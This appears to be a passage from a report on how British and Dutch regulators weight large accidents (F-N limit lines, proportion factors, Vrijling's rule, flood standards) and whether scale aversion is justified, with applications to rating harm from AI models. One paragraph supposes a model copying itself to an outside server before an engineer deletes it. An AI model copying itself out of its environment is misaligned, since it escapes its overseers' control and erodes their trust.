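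Suppose a warehouse company could also spend £3 million to prevent 0.45 deaths over 25 years, but in accidents that each kill one person. If an inspector uses a factor of 2 for the warehouse and 10 for the toxic cloud, only the chemical plant has to spend the money. A death in the cloud then counts five times as much as a death in the warehouse. A weighted sum would give the same result with an exponent α of about 1.35, because 100^0.35 is about 5.

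The two methods differ in two ways, however. A weighted sum with an exponent above 1 gives each death more weight indefinitely as accidents get larger, whereas a proportion factor stops rising if it has a maximum. HSE mentioned 10 as a possible maximum in one circular, but in the other it said "at least 10" for risks at the limit. The factor also doesn't change the estimate of expected deaths, so anyone who disagrees with the inspector can see that both measures prevent 0.45 deaths and that the inspector treated those deaths differently.

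### HSE's screening tool

HSE also had a tool, ARICOMAH, that gave large accidents extra weight in the risk estimate itself. HSE developed it as a quick method for its assessors because operators were reluctant to pay for full risk assessments, which are slow and need specialist skills. An assessor entered the largest number of people that an accident at the site could kill and the frequency of that accident. The tool assumed an F-N curve with a slope of −1 for smaller accidents and calculated a weighted sum, which HSE called a risk integral. The assessor could use the result to decide how thorough the operator's risk assessment had to be, how much evidence of ALARP to ask for and what proportion factor to apply.

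In its COMAH guidance, HSE gives boundary values for the tool but not the exponent. The values imply an α of about 1.4. On the line F = 0.01/N, if no accident kills more than 1,000 people, expected deaths come to 0.075 a year, or 75,000 per million years. That is exactly HSE's upper boundary for expected deaths. The lower boundary fits a line a hundred times lower on which no accident kills more than 100 people. Calculating the weighted sums for the same two lines with α = 1.4 gives results close to HSE's:

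| Per million years | HSE's boundary for expected deaths | HSE's boundary for the weighted sum | Weighted sum with α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper boundary | 75,000 | 500,000 | 520,000 |
| Lower boundary | 520 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

With this exponent, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 631 accidents that kill one person each. The two chemical plants from the first section each have 100,000 expected deaths per million years, so both are above HSE's upper boundary for expected deaths. Their weighted sums, however, fall on opposite sides of the 500,000 boundary for that measure. The sum is 100,000 for the plant that kills one person at a time and about 1.6 million for the plant that kills 1,000 people at once.

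In a paper presented at an Institution of Chemical Engineers symposium, O'Donnell of HSE describes a review that HSE had commissioned. The review found some support for considering scale aversion in the decision as a whole, but the balance of specialist opinion was against including it in the numerical estimate of risk.

O'Donnell adds that an exponent above 1 could make decisions inconsistent through "salami slicing". A developer might want to build homes for 100 people near a chemical plant, all within reach of the same toxic cloud. With an exponent of 1.4, the weighted sum is 631 times the frequency of the cloud if planners assess all the homes together. If the developer submits ten applications, each for homes for 10 people, and planners assess each one alone, the ten sums add up to only 251 times the frequency. The developer would gain nothing by splitting the application if planners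 used expected deaths, which are the same either way.

The tool could also lead an assessor to count the size of an accident twice. The weighted sum already made a site with a possible disaster look riskier. An assessor could set a higher proportion factor because of that result, then raise it again because many people could die at once.

HSE eventually told assessors to base their judgments on expected deaths, citing research that questioned "explicit mathematic scale aversion", although the tool still calculated the weighted sum. It kept the instruction to consider large accidents when judging gross disproportion, so scale aversion moved from the risk estimate to the decision about what operators had to spend.

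### The guidance in 2026

Companies still have a legal duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. On a page it updated in June 2025, HSE announced a review of its 2001 guidelines for inspectors on judging whether risks are ALARP. It has moved the old versions and *Reducing risks, protecting people* to the National Archive. It plans to republish the framework of three regions as web pages and does not intend to change the principles.

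HSE has withdrawn both the circular with the limit line and the one with the proportion factors. The slope of −1, the factors from 1 to 10 and the screening tool's boundaries are therefore evidence of how HSE has reasoned, but inspectors can no longer cite those circulars as current instructions. ALARP remains in use. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* still explained it in February 2026, and the British government applies it to the nuclear industry in *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*.

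The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum is also preparing new guidance for major hazard sites. CATCH (2025), an industry network, invited comments on the draft until 27 February 2026. The draft covers the whole process from identifying possible accidents to demonstrating ALARP. According to Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, the forum wrote it because too little good practice had been published and regulators and companies were assessing these risks inconsistently.

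## The Dutch criteria: a limit that falls with the square of the deaths

Dutch regulators also compare the F-N curve of a hazardous site with a limit line, but they chose a slope of −2. For a single establishment with large quantities of dangerous substances, such as a chemical plant, the yearly limit is

F = 0.001 / N²

As Jongejan recounts, the Dutch government first developed this line for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and later applied it to all major hazard sites.

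### From filling stations to national policy

In the 1970s, companies planned to ship large amounts of liquefied gas into the Netherlands, where housing is close to industry. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history covering 1970 to 1990, describes a public debate in 1975 about gas tankers in Rotterdam harbour. Some people imagined explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb, and engineers responded by trying to quantify the danger.

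LPG soon brought the problem into ordinary neighbourhoods, because low taxes made it a popular car fuel and more and more companies applied to open filling stations. In 1978 a road tanker exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed more than 200 people. *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) gives a participant's account of the Dutch response. The chief inspector of environmental protection issued temporary rules that year. They allowed no homes within 25 metres of a station's tank, up to two between 25 and 50 metres, eight between 50 and 100, and fifteen between 100 and 150. The rules limited how many people one explosion could reach but took no account of how likely an explosion was.

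The regional authority for the Rijnmond, the industrial area west of Rotterdam, wanted to know the likelihood as well. It commissioned a risk analysis of six installations, modelled on the British study of Canvey Island. The analysis showed that engineers could estimate such risks, but that the work was slow and expensive, so the environment ministry had software developed to do the calculations. The chemical companies that had taken part in the study refused to help develop it, saying they would not build weapons for the "enemy".

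These estimates did not settle which risks were acceptable. A government committee on LPG noticed that always choosing the safest alternative might mean doing nothing, unless it declared some remaining risk acceptable. In February 1984 the government presented a memorandum on LPG that set limits for individual and societal risk. About 800 filling stations failed to meet them. The authorities dealt with only 204 because they lacked money, and they did not take stock of the rest until after a fireworks explosion in Enschede in 2000.

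In 1989 the Dutch government's national policy paper *Premises for Risk Management* set limits for hazards in general. According to Ale, one of its aims was to find a workable way to express the observation that the public gives much more weight to the size of a major accident's consequences than to their probability. Farmer had given a similar reason for his line. This attitude explains why a government might want a slope steeper than −1, but it would support −1.5 as well as −2.

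### A limit that authorities could exceed

In 1989 the government put off making the limits binding until it knew more. Ale explains that outside the chemical industry hardly anyone knew how large the actual risks were, so nobody could say how the limits would affect planning and permits.

The External Safety Decree of 2004 then made the limit on individual risk binding. Individual risk is the yearly risk of death for a person who is always present at a given place. Authorities had to refuse a permit if it would leave schools, hospitals or more than two homes per hectare where that risk was above one in a million.

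Societal risk kept a weaker status. *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, a report by VROM, the ministry then responsible for housing, planning and the environment, calls the line an "orientation value" and says there are no hard legal limits. An authority could approve a plant whose curve crossed the line, but it had to justify doing so, and the permit was harder to defend. TU Delft adds that the authority had to justify the risk even if the curve stayed below the line.

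Jongejan reports that the government let Amsterdam's Schiphol airport exceed the criterion for industrial establishments because meeting it would have cost too much. He thinks limits on societal risk should vary with the cost of reducing it, because they are meant to balance costs and benefits, whereas limits on individual risk protect people from unfair exposure. According to the Ministerie van VROM, two government advisory councils also objected that the same orientation value applied to a simple LPG station and to a large chemical complex with many installations.

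For dangerous goods on roads, railways and waterways, the Dutch criterion is 0.01/N² a year for each kilometre. This is ten times the limit for an establishment, and the total it allows grows with the length of the route. The limit for nuclear plants is the same as for other establishments, but it looks stricter because Koessler and colleagues quote it as 0.00001/N² for 10 × N deaths. N = 1 therefore stands for ten deaths, for which both formulas give one in 100,000 a year.

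Since 2024, the Environment and Planning Act has combined the rules on industrial risk with the rest of planning and environmental law. The government had announced the reform in 2005, but Ale writes that the complexity of the necessary information systems delayed it.

### Vrijling's rule

A rule from flood protection offers a mathematical argument for the square. The Dutch advisory committee on water defences published an early version in 1985, and J. K. Vrijling, a professor at Delft, developed it with colleagues in the 1990s. They start with the whole country, because many local risks that each seem acceptable can add up to a national risk that does not. For any one activity, the rule requires that

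E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100 × β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year, and σ(N) is its standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly number varies. The factor k, usually 3, sets how much this variation counts. The policy factor β makes the budget larger for voluntary risks with a direct benefit, such as mountain climbing, and smaller for risks that other people impose.

To see where the slope comes from, imagine a single site with a probability p each year of an accident that kills exactly N people. Its expected deaths are pN, and its standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)), which is close to N√p when p is small. If p is 1 in 10,000 and N is 100, expected deaths are 0.01 a year while the standard deviation is 1, a hundred times as large. For such a rare accident we can ignore the first term, so the rule becomes

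k × N × √p ≤ budget

and squaring both sides gives

p ≤ (budget / k)² / N²

The permitted probability therefore falls with the square of the deaths.

TU Delft compares this site with one that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills one person. Expected deaths are again 0.01, but the standard deviation is only about 0.1. With k = 3, the left side of the rule is 3.01 for the site that could kill 100 people and 0.31 for the site that could kill one.

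The same reasoning can reproduce the Dutch limit for establishments. If the country has 1,000 independent sites, the standard deviation of the national total is N√(1,000p), so the limit for each site is

p ≤ (100β / (3 × √1,000))² / N²

With β = 0.03, this comes to 0.001/N². But TU Delft's table of policy factors gives β = 0.01 for factories and LPG stations, which would make the limit nine times lower. The government had also set its LPG limits in 1984, a year before the committee published its rule. Someone seems to have chosen β = 0.03 to match the existing line. The rule can still provide a rationale for the line, but the match is not independent evidence for it.

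The rule also gives a slope of −2 however strongly society dislikes large accidents. TU Delft calls k the "risk aversion index", but doubling k only lowers the line by a factor of four. Even if k were 0.1, the standard deviation would be the larger term for any accident with a probability below 1 in 100, and the slope would approach −2 for much rarer accidents. Only k = 0 gives a slope of −1 throughout. Someone who thinks large accidents are only slightly worse than the same number of separate deaths cannot express this by choosing a small k, because the exponent comes from using the standard deviation.

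When events are frequent, however, the inverse-square limit no longer follows. Model A from the first section causes 10,000 incidents a year of one unit of harm each, so the standard deviation of its yearly harm is √10,000, or 100 units. Model B causes one incident a year of 10,000 units, so its standard deviation is 10,000 units.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
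| Standard deviation | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm plus 3 standard deviations | 10,300 | 40,000 |

By this measure B is about four times as bad as A. If A's total were the maximum allowed, B could have an incident about once every ten years. A limit line through A with a slope of −2 would allow B only one every 10,000 years. Vrijling's rule therefore supports treating B as worse, but not using the Dutch slope to compare the two models.

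### Britain and the Netherlands compared

HSE's circular extended the British 50-death criterion along a line with a slope of −1. Next to that line, the Dutch limit for an establishment looks extremely strict:

| Deaths (N) | British limit, 0.01/N | Dutch limit, 0.001/N² | Dutch limit stricter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years | 100 |
| 50 | once in 5,000 years | once in 2.5 million years | 500 |
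| 100 | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | once in a billion years | 10,000 |

Only the factor for 50 deaths compares the Dutch limit with the original British criterion; the others depend on the slope HSE chose. For more than ten deaths, the Dutch limit is even lower than the line below which HSE considered societal risk broadly acceptable.

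The two chemical plants in the first section both exceed the British line by a factor of ten. The plant that kills one resident every ten years exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of 100, and the plant that kills 1,000 people once in 10,000 years exceeds it by a factor of 100,000.

No one could confirm from experience that a plant has a disaster only once in a billion years, but accidents across the whole country give a rough check for smaller death tolls. If 1,000 sites were all at the Dutch limit, an accident with at least 20 deaths would happen about once in 400 years. The Enschede explosion killed more than 20 people eleven years after the policy paper. One accident proves little, but it is easier to explain if some sites were far above the limit.

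*Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compares Britain and the Netherlands and warns that criteria with the same number may not mean the same thing, because their legal and historical contexts differ widely. For example, in Britain, HSE does not usually ask for further reductions when individual risk is below one in a million a year, but under the Dutch decree of 2004 that figure was the highest risk that authorities could allow for new housing. If a new plant would expose a nearby housing estate to a risk of five in a million a year, the risk would fall in Britain's tolerable region, where the operator must keep it ALARP. A Dutch authority would have had to refuse the permit.

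The British and Dutch limits for large accidents also imposed different duties, which we miss if we compare only the heights of the two lines. A British operator whose risk was below HSE's upper line still had to show that the risk was ALARP, which could mean reducing it further. The Dutch authority could accept a risk whose curve was above the line, but had to explain why.

Ale was surprised that land use and levels of risk nevertheless turned out very similar in the two countries. This may be partly because cost influenced how far people actually reduced the risk in both. The British ALARP duty continued below a lenient limit, while the Dutch government made an exception to its strict limit for Schiphol and left hundreds of filling stations as they were, in both cases because of the cost. An AI developer that copied the Dutch slope but treated it as an absolute limit would therefore have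 a much stricter system than the Dutch one.

### Floods

The Dutch government counted flood deaths differently. After a storm surge killed 1,835 people in 1953, it set up the Delta Committee, which looked for the level of protection that minimised the cost of defences plus expected flood losses. Jongejan found that cost-benefit analyses for flood defences still valued deaths linearly in 2008, so one flood that killed 1,000 people counted as much as 1,000 floods that killed one person each.

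He illustrates the difference by valuing one death at €1 million. On a linear scale, 100 deaths in one flood count as €100 million. If the value rises with the square of the number of deaths, they count as €10 billion, and deaths could then outweigh everything else in the analysis.

Vrijling's rule would have required far more protection than the Dutch had. TU Delft applies the rule to 100 dike rings, which are areas enclosed by flood defences and high ground, and obtains a limit of 0.11/N² for each. That would allow a flood as deadly as the 1953 flood only once in about 30 million years. The defences of Central Holland had to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. The two figures differ by a factor of 3,000. They are not strictly comparable, because a dike can fail before water flows over it and builders may make it higher than the law requires, but this can hardly explain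 so large a gap.

Jongejan also compared F-N curves and found a much higher societal risk from floods than from industry. He argues that it can make sense to accept a higher risk from floods if that risk costs more to reduce, and he did not conclude that the government should move money from chemical safety to dikes. His argument could justify different heights for the two limits. It does not explain why the hundredth death in an explosion should add more to the total than the first, when the hundredth death in a flood adds the same as the first.

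The government could remove this inconsistency by dropping the square for industry as well. Jongejan doubts this would work, because the expected number of deaths from very rare accidents is usually negligible and unlikely to reflect the anxiety that large accidents cause. His objection would apply to floods too.

New standards in force since 2017 set a tolerable probability of failure for the main flood defences. TU Delft says the government's 2014 proposals for these standards drew on an approach with three tests: a limit on individual risk, a limit on societal risk and a comparison of costs and benefits. The strictest test determines the acceptable probability of a flood.

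In the textbook's example, each person in a flooded area has a 10% chance of dying. To keep individual risk at or below one in 100,000 a year, the area must flood no more than once in 10,000 years. At that frequency, the societal limit of 0.11/N² allows about 33 deaths. If a flood could kill more people than that, the societal limit is stricter than the individual one. A large death toll can therefore tighten the standard more than it would in a cost-benefit analysis that values deaths linearly. Dutch flood policy has thus moved closer to the industrial criteria, although its standards are failure probabilities and not F-N limit lines.

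## Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

The Dutch government gave extra weight to large industrial accidents, but its cost-benefit analyses of flooding gave no extra weight to large floods. Defenders of such scale aversion argue that people want it, that large accidents damage trust and institutions, that a community can absorb many small losses but not one huge one, and that averages ignore who bears a risk and who agreed to it.

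### What scale aversion is not

Suppose one accident killed 100 people one year, and 100 accidents killed one person each the next year. Both years are over, so nothing about them is uncertain. Someone who is scale averse still thinks the first year was worse.

Risk aversion in expected utility theory is a different attitude. In that theory, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome and judges a gamble by the probability-weighted average of those values. If each further death in a year seems worse to her than the one before, she will prefer 100 certain deaths to an even chance of 0 or 200. But she considers only each year's total, so she thinks the two years above were equally bad.

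Risk aversion and scale aversion give very different results for models A and B from the first section, which both cause 10,000 units of expected harm a year. A risk-averse person who squares each year's total harm and takes the average gets about 100 million for A and 200 million for B, so B is twice as bad. A scale-averse person who squares the harm of each event and adds up the results gets 10,000 for A and 100 million for B, so B is 10,000 times as bad. Jongejan, following a derivation by Bedford, therefore warns against reading the exponent α in a weighted sum as a measure of risk aversion. The two attitudes nearly coincide only when accidents are so rare that a year almost never has more than one, because the year's total is then either zero or the harm from a single accident.

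People can also be averse to unknown probabilities. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, retells an example by Nichols and Zeckhauser about two equally effective medical treatments. One gives each patient a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer. The other has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of carrying a 1 in 100 risk, so its average risk is also 1 in 1,000. A doctor who chooses the first because its risk is better known would make the same choice for a single patient, when no large accident is possible.

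If 1,000 patients take the drug, however, the doctor has another reason to prefer the first treatment. Both treatments are expected to cause one case of cancer, but the second has a 10% chance of causing about ten. When many people share the same unknown risk, their harms tend to occur together or not at all. An auditor who is unsure how often a model misbehaves faces the same problem, because an error in the estimated rate applies to every session. More testing can reduce this uncertainty but would not make B's single event any smaller.

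Finally, people can give a risk extra weight because it is rare. Momal interprets Farmer's slope of −1.5 this way. He multiplies severity by probability raised to the power of about two-thirds, so a risk with a probability of one in a million counts for 100 times its expected harm, whether it would kill one person or a thousand. On the graph, his formula produces the same lines of equal risk as one that gives extra weight to severity. We therefore cannot tell from the slope of a limit line whether the person who drew it was worried about how large an accident would be or how rare.

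### Do people want it?

Farmer and the Dutch government both appealed to public attitudes. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers inferred these attitudes from the way people seemed to tolerate everyday hazards but worried about possible disasters. Researchers have since tested this inference by asking people to choose between risks to others.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews 19 results from such studies on whether people prefer the less spread-out of two gambles with the same expected deaths. Strictly, this tests risk aversion over total deaths, but most of the questions concern a single possible event, and those also test scale aversion. In 13 of the 19, people preferred the gamble with the larger possible disaster. Three results showed the opposite preference and three were mixed.

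The three studies that found aversion to large accidents are Hammerton and colleagues' *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hubert and colleagues (1991), and Itaoka and colleagues (2006). Studies that did not find it include Fischhoff (1983), Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), and Rheinberger (2010), who used two methods.

| Study | What people had to do | Deaths at stake | More often preferred |
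|---|---|---|---|
| Hammerton and colleagues | Choose between a certain loss and a gamble | 100 | Avoiding the large accident |
| Fischhoff | Choose between a certain loss and a gamble | 100 to 100,000 | Risking the large accident |
| Hubert and colleagues | Choose between two gambles | 10 to 1,000 | Avoiding the large accident |
| Jones-Lee and Loomes | Rank several options | 25 to 30 | Risking the large accident |
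| Itaoka and colleagues | Choose between options that differ in several features | 4,000 to 20,000 | Avoiding the large accident |
| Rheinberger | Choose between two gambles | Up to 100 | Risking the large accident |
| Rheinberger | Choose between options that differ in several features | 1 to 6 a year | Risking the large accident |

The number of deaths does not explain the disagreement, since at least 70% of people chose the gamble in every version of Fischhoff's question, which went as high as 100,000 deaths. One possible explanation is that a gamble offers a chance that nobody dies. Model B has the same appeal because it may go a whole year without an incident, whereas Model A will not.

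The results may depend more on who was asked. Jongejan cites Hubert's study as evidence that decision-makers give more weight to large accidents, and most of the nuclear professionals in Momal's survey were also averse to them. Carlsson and colleagues (2012) put similar questions to the public and to experts. The public preferred to risk the larger accident, and the experts' answers were mixed. Officials who justify a steep limit line by citing public opinion may therefore be describing their own attitude or that of their colleagues.

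Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge that these studies have serious limits. The choices are hypothetical, few people are used to making decisions for a whole society, and the questions usually tell them to ignore costs. The wording can also reverse the result. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would result in exactly 400 deaths, and the other had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. A regulator who derived α from these answers would get a value below 1 from the first wording and above 1 from the second.

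Research on floods suggests another reason why people can seem scale averse. In *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, Prevaes (2023) gave people a series of choices about flood risk and fitted their answers to a version of prospect theory, a model of how people actually judge gains and losses. He found that each additional unit of loss mattered less to people than the one before, which is the opposite of scale aversion. But they also gave too much weight to small probabilities, and treated all probabilities below about 1 in 100 as largely the same.

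Suppose one flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both cause 0.01 expected deaths a year. Someone who cannot tell the two probabilities apart will think the larger flood is worse, perhaps almost ten times worse, even if they are not scale averse.

Prevaes recalculated the Dutch flood standards using the preferences he had measured. He found that the optimal flood probabilities would generally be about ten times lower, at an extra cost of €37 per resident per year. The way people weight small probabilities contributed most to this change. The government could follow these preferences because citizens hold them, but it would then pay for safety partly because people misjudge how rare floods are. It would also struggle to explain the benefit, since people who see no difference between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000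 chance of flooding would not notice a tenfold improvement.

People may even worry less about a risk when many others share it. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, cite studies in which people were less willing to buy earthquake insurance when researchers described the risk as affecting the whole community. People may be expecting help rather than judging a shared disaster to be less bad. In research on flood preparedness, people felt less need to act because they assumed the government or their neighbours would step in.

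Even a clear majority for scale aversion would not settle whether regulators should adopt it. Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, argue that officials are morally obliged to save as many lives as possible. Suppose a regulator can pay for only one of two measures. The first removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100 people, preventing 0.1 expected deaths. The second prevents 0.2 expected deaths in accidents that each kill one person. With an exponent of 1.4, roughly the value implied by HSE's screening tool, the first measure scores 0.63 and the second 0.2. The regulator would therefore choose the first measure, which saves half as many lives on average.

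Freeman and Portney reply that the public cares about more than the statistical size of a risk, and that economists should include these concerns in their models before dismissing them as irrational. This is a good reason to find out what people are worried about. If they fear that a disaster would ruin their town, for example, an analyst can estimate that damage directly, which is much more informative than saying that they are averse to large numbers of deaths.

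### Damage to trust and institutions

A large accident can cause further harm through people's reactions to it. They may stop trusting a regulator, an industry may have to close, and frightened people may make more dangerous choices. After a plane crash, for example, some travellers drive instead of flying, although driving is far riskier. If a crash kills 100 people and the switch to driving leads to 30 more deaths on the roads, the total is 130. 100 deaths in separate car accidents would probably not change how anyone travels.

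These further harms are real, but they do not depend only on how many people the accident killed. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff considered the common proposal to measure an accident's impact on society by N^α, where N is the number of deaths and α is greater than 1. Drawing on several empirical studies, they concluded that there was too little justification for using any function of N. One reason was that people treat accidents as signals of trouble to come, and even an accident with few deaths can alarm them.

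The canoeing accident in Lyme Bay, which led the government to license such trips, was a case of this kind. On the Dutch scale, its four deaths count as much as 16 deaths in separate accidents, which would hardly explain the response. The public reacted to what the accident suggested about companies that take young people on dangerous trips. But a train crash with many victims may cause little lasting alarm if people understand what went wrong and believe the railway is otherwise safe.

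This objection matters for AI because a model's misbehaviour can be alarming even when it does little damage. If a model copies itself to an outside server and an engineer deletes the copy within a minute, the direct harm may be close to zero. Customers and regulators could still lose more trust than they would after a model deleted a company's records through an ordinary programming error. Applying an exponent to the direct harm would wrongly rank the deleted records as the worse event.

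An analyst who includes people's reactions to an accident also has to separate what the accident reveals from the harm those reactions cause, to avoid counting the same bad news twice. If an accident reveals that a plant is more dangerous than its operator thought, the analyst should raise the estimated frequency of future accidents, but not the severity of this one, because it did not create that danger. But when an accident at a hospital makes people lose trust and stop going there for treatment, it has caused new harm, which the analyst should add to its severity.

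### What a community can absorb

A town can usually cope with one death every ten years. If 1,000 of its 10,000 residents die on one day, it may lose so many teachers, doctors and employers that life becomes much harder for the survivors. Jongejan reports this as a possible justification for scale aversion, because larger accidents do more to affect a community's ability to function, socially and economically.

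The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the same reasoning to a whole country. Rheinberger and Treich describe his comparison of three problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population at the time, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He would therefore deal with the first problem first, but he worries that many people would put it last.

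His argument is plausible at that size, because hardly any institution could continue as before. It gives much less support to an exponent that applies from two deaths upward. Ten deaths in a city of a million do not threaten its ability to function, but the Dutch criterion squares the number of deaths and so counts them as a hundred. The damage also depends on the size of the community. An accident with 100 deaths could destroy a village of 200 people but not a large city, and a limit line based on N treats the two accidents alike.

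Many small accidents can also overwhelm a community if they happen close together. If 1,000 residents of the town die in separate accidents within a month, the schools and hospitals lose as many staff as they would in a single explosion. The argument therefore supports concern about the total loss over a short period. This concern is closer to the risk-averse attitude, under which B was twice as bad as A, than to scale aversion, under which B was 10,000 times as bad.

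The relationships between the victims matter too. The president and vice-president of the United States do not travel together, because losing both would do far more damage to the government than losing one. If each flight has a one in a million chance of crashing, travelling separately reduces the chance that both die from one in a million to one in a trillion, though it almost doubles the chance that at least one dies.

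The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in which it is better for people to risk dying together. A family of four has to fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. If each takes a different aircraft, exactly one of them dies and the other three grieve. If they all take the same one, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that all survive. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and each person has the same chance of survival, but flying together nearly eliminates bereavement. Under a scale-averse rule, they should split up.

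So deaths alone may be a poor measure of how bad an accident is. Momal unintentionally illustrates this when he argues that averages are misleading. He compares a 10% chance that a one-gram grain of sand falls on your head with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a one-kilogram stone does. The expected weight is 0.1 grams in both cases, but only the stone is worth worrying about. The example is convincing because weight is a bad measure of injury. If we estimate the injuries instead, the grain of sand causes none and the stone may kill, so the ordinary average already shows that the stone is worse. Similarly, an analyst who thinks that an accident could ruin a town should include the ruin in the severity, along with the deaths. (Losses from which no one could ever recover, such as human extinction, raise further questions because they are irreversible.)

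### Who bears the risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejects judging risks only by averages, whatever their scale. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) argues that people take risks or impose them on others, rather than risks simply existing. It matters whether someone risks their own life or another person's to make a fortune, even if the probability of death is the same. A calculation of expected harm leaves out who imposed the risk, whether they did so intentionally and whether the people exposed to it agreed.

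Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The benefits to the whole country may outweigh the damage to health, but the neighbours bear all of that damage and receive only a small part of the benefits. He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks through the actions of others. Except in unusual cases, this right can be overridden only when that is in the exposed person's own interest. Whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify exposing that particular person, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

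Nearly everything we do exposes someone else to a small risk. A driver endangers pedestrians, many of whom gain nothing from the trip, so what Hansson's right would forbid depends on how often he would allow exceptions. Even if we accept the right as he states it, it does not support scale aversion. Every resident near the two chemical plants in the first section faces the same individual risk. If neither group agreed to it, both have the same complaint, although only one plant could kill 1,000 people at once.

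Linnerooth-Buyer tries to connect consent with large accidents. She distinguishes an aversion to many deaths from an aversion to a collective fate, in which one event decides what happens to a whole group and individuals can do little about it. She imagines 1,000 people who each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. They might face it separately, as people with high cholesterol do, or there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that one disaster kills them all. Someone may prefer the separate risks because each person has some control over their own. She thinks this preference is easier to defend than one based on the number of deaths, because the latter seems to treat a life as more valuable when others are lost at the same time.

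Her distinction helps explain why people fear chemical plants more than driving. It doesn't justify an exponent, though, because control and accident size can vary separately. People who breathe polluted air have little control over the risk, even if the pollution kills them one by one. Mountaineers on the same rope have chosen a danger that could kill them all together. If control and consent are what matter, the regulator should assess them directly. For an AI model, the relevant distinction might be between a company that chose to let the model manage its records and customers who didn't know the model had access to their data.

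### Fairness can make a disaster more likely

A regulator's concern for fairness can conflict with a special concern about large accidents, though Hansson's objection might suggest that the two go together. Keeney (1980) proved this in *Equity and Public Risk*. Suppose two people live near a hazard. In the unfair arrangement, one has a 20% chance of dying and the other has none. In the fair arrangement, each has a 10% chance, and their deaths are independent. Expected deaths are 0.2 in both cases. But the fair arrangement has a 10% × 10% = 1% chance that both die, which is impossible under the unfair one. It also has an 81% chance that nobody dies, compared with 80% under the unfair one.

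A regulator who wants above all to avoid the double death must therefore put the whole risk on one person. Keeney showed more generally that someone who judges risks only by the number of deaths and always prefers the fairer distribution must be willing to accept a greater chance of many deaths in return for a greater chance of none. In this report's terms, their exponent must be below 1.

Hammerton and colleagues tested this conflict by asking people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. With 100 people, the independent risks give about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. Keeney's preference for fairness implies choosing the independent risks, but a majority preferred the certain death. However, because the victim was unidentified, each person's chance of dying was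 1/N under both options, so people could choose the certain death without accepting an unfair distribution of risk.

Keeney's proof also depends on the independence of the individual risks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this limits its relevance to real disasters, in which the same explosion or flood threatens everyone nearby. They extend the result to risks that are linked. The example with two people shows how much the link matters:

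| Individual risks | How the deaths are linked | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | Only one person is at risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% and 10% | Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 10% and 10% | Both die or neither does | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% and 10% | Never both | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Expected deaths are 0.2 in every row. The last row is fair to each person and has no chance of a double death. It could describe two workers who draw lots to decide which of them does a dangerous job. The third row is just as fair, but a double death is ten times as likely as in the second. Fairness therefore doesn't always make a disaster more likely, but a regulator can't assume that a rule against large accidents will also protect individuals from an unfair share of the risk. The regulator also needs a separate limit on individual risk, as Britain and the Netherlands have.

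### How much further harm an exponent assumes

Damage to trust, institutions and communities can make a large accident worse than the same number of separate deaths. All of this belongs in the severity estimate, so it needs no weight beyond expected harm. A regulator might still use an exponent as a rough substitute for estimating these harms, and we can calculate how much further harm the exponent then assumes. For an accident that kills 100 people:

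| Exponent α | The accident counts as this many separate deaths | Further harm assumed, in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 158 | 58 |
| 1.4 | 631 | 531 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 9,900 |

The plane crash that led to 30 more road deaths would justify an exponent of only about 1.06. To justify the Dutch exponent of 2 by further harm alone, an accident that killed 100 people would have to do additional damage as bad as 9,900 deaths. An accident could do that much damage, such as by starting a war or leading a country to replace a safe source of electricity with a much deadlier one, but it is not reasonable to assume this of every explosion at a chemical plant.

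Model B's single event causes 10,000 units of direct harm, and an exponent of 1.4 would add about 388,000 units of further harm. The true figure might be that high if the company that lost its records goes bankrupt and its customers lose their savings. If the company has a backup, even 10,000 units may be an overestimate. An exponent gives the same figure in both cases, but someone who knows how companies use the model can investigate which is more likely.

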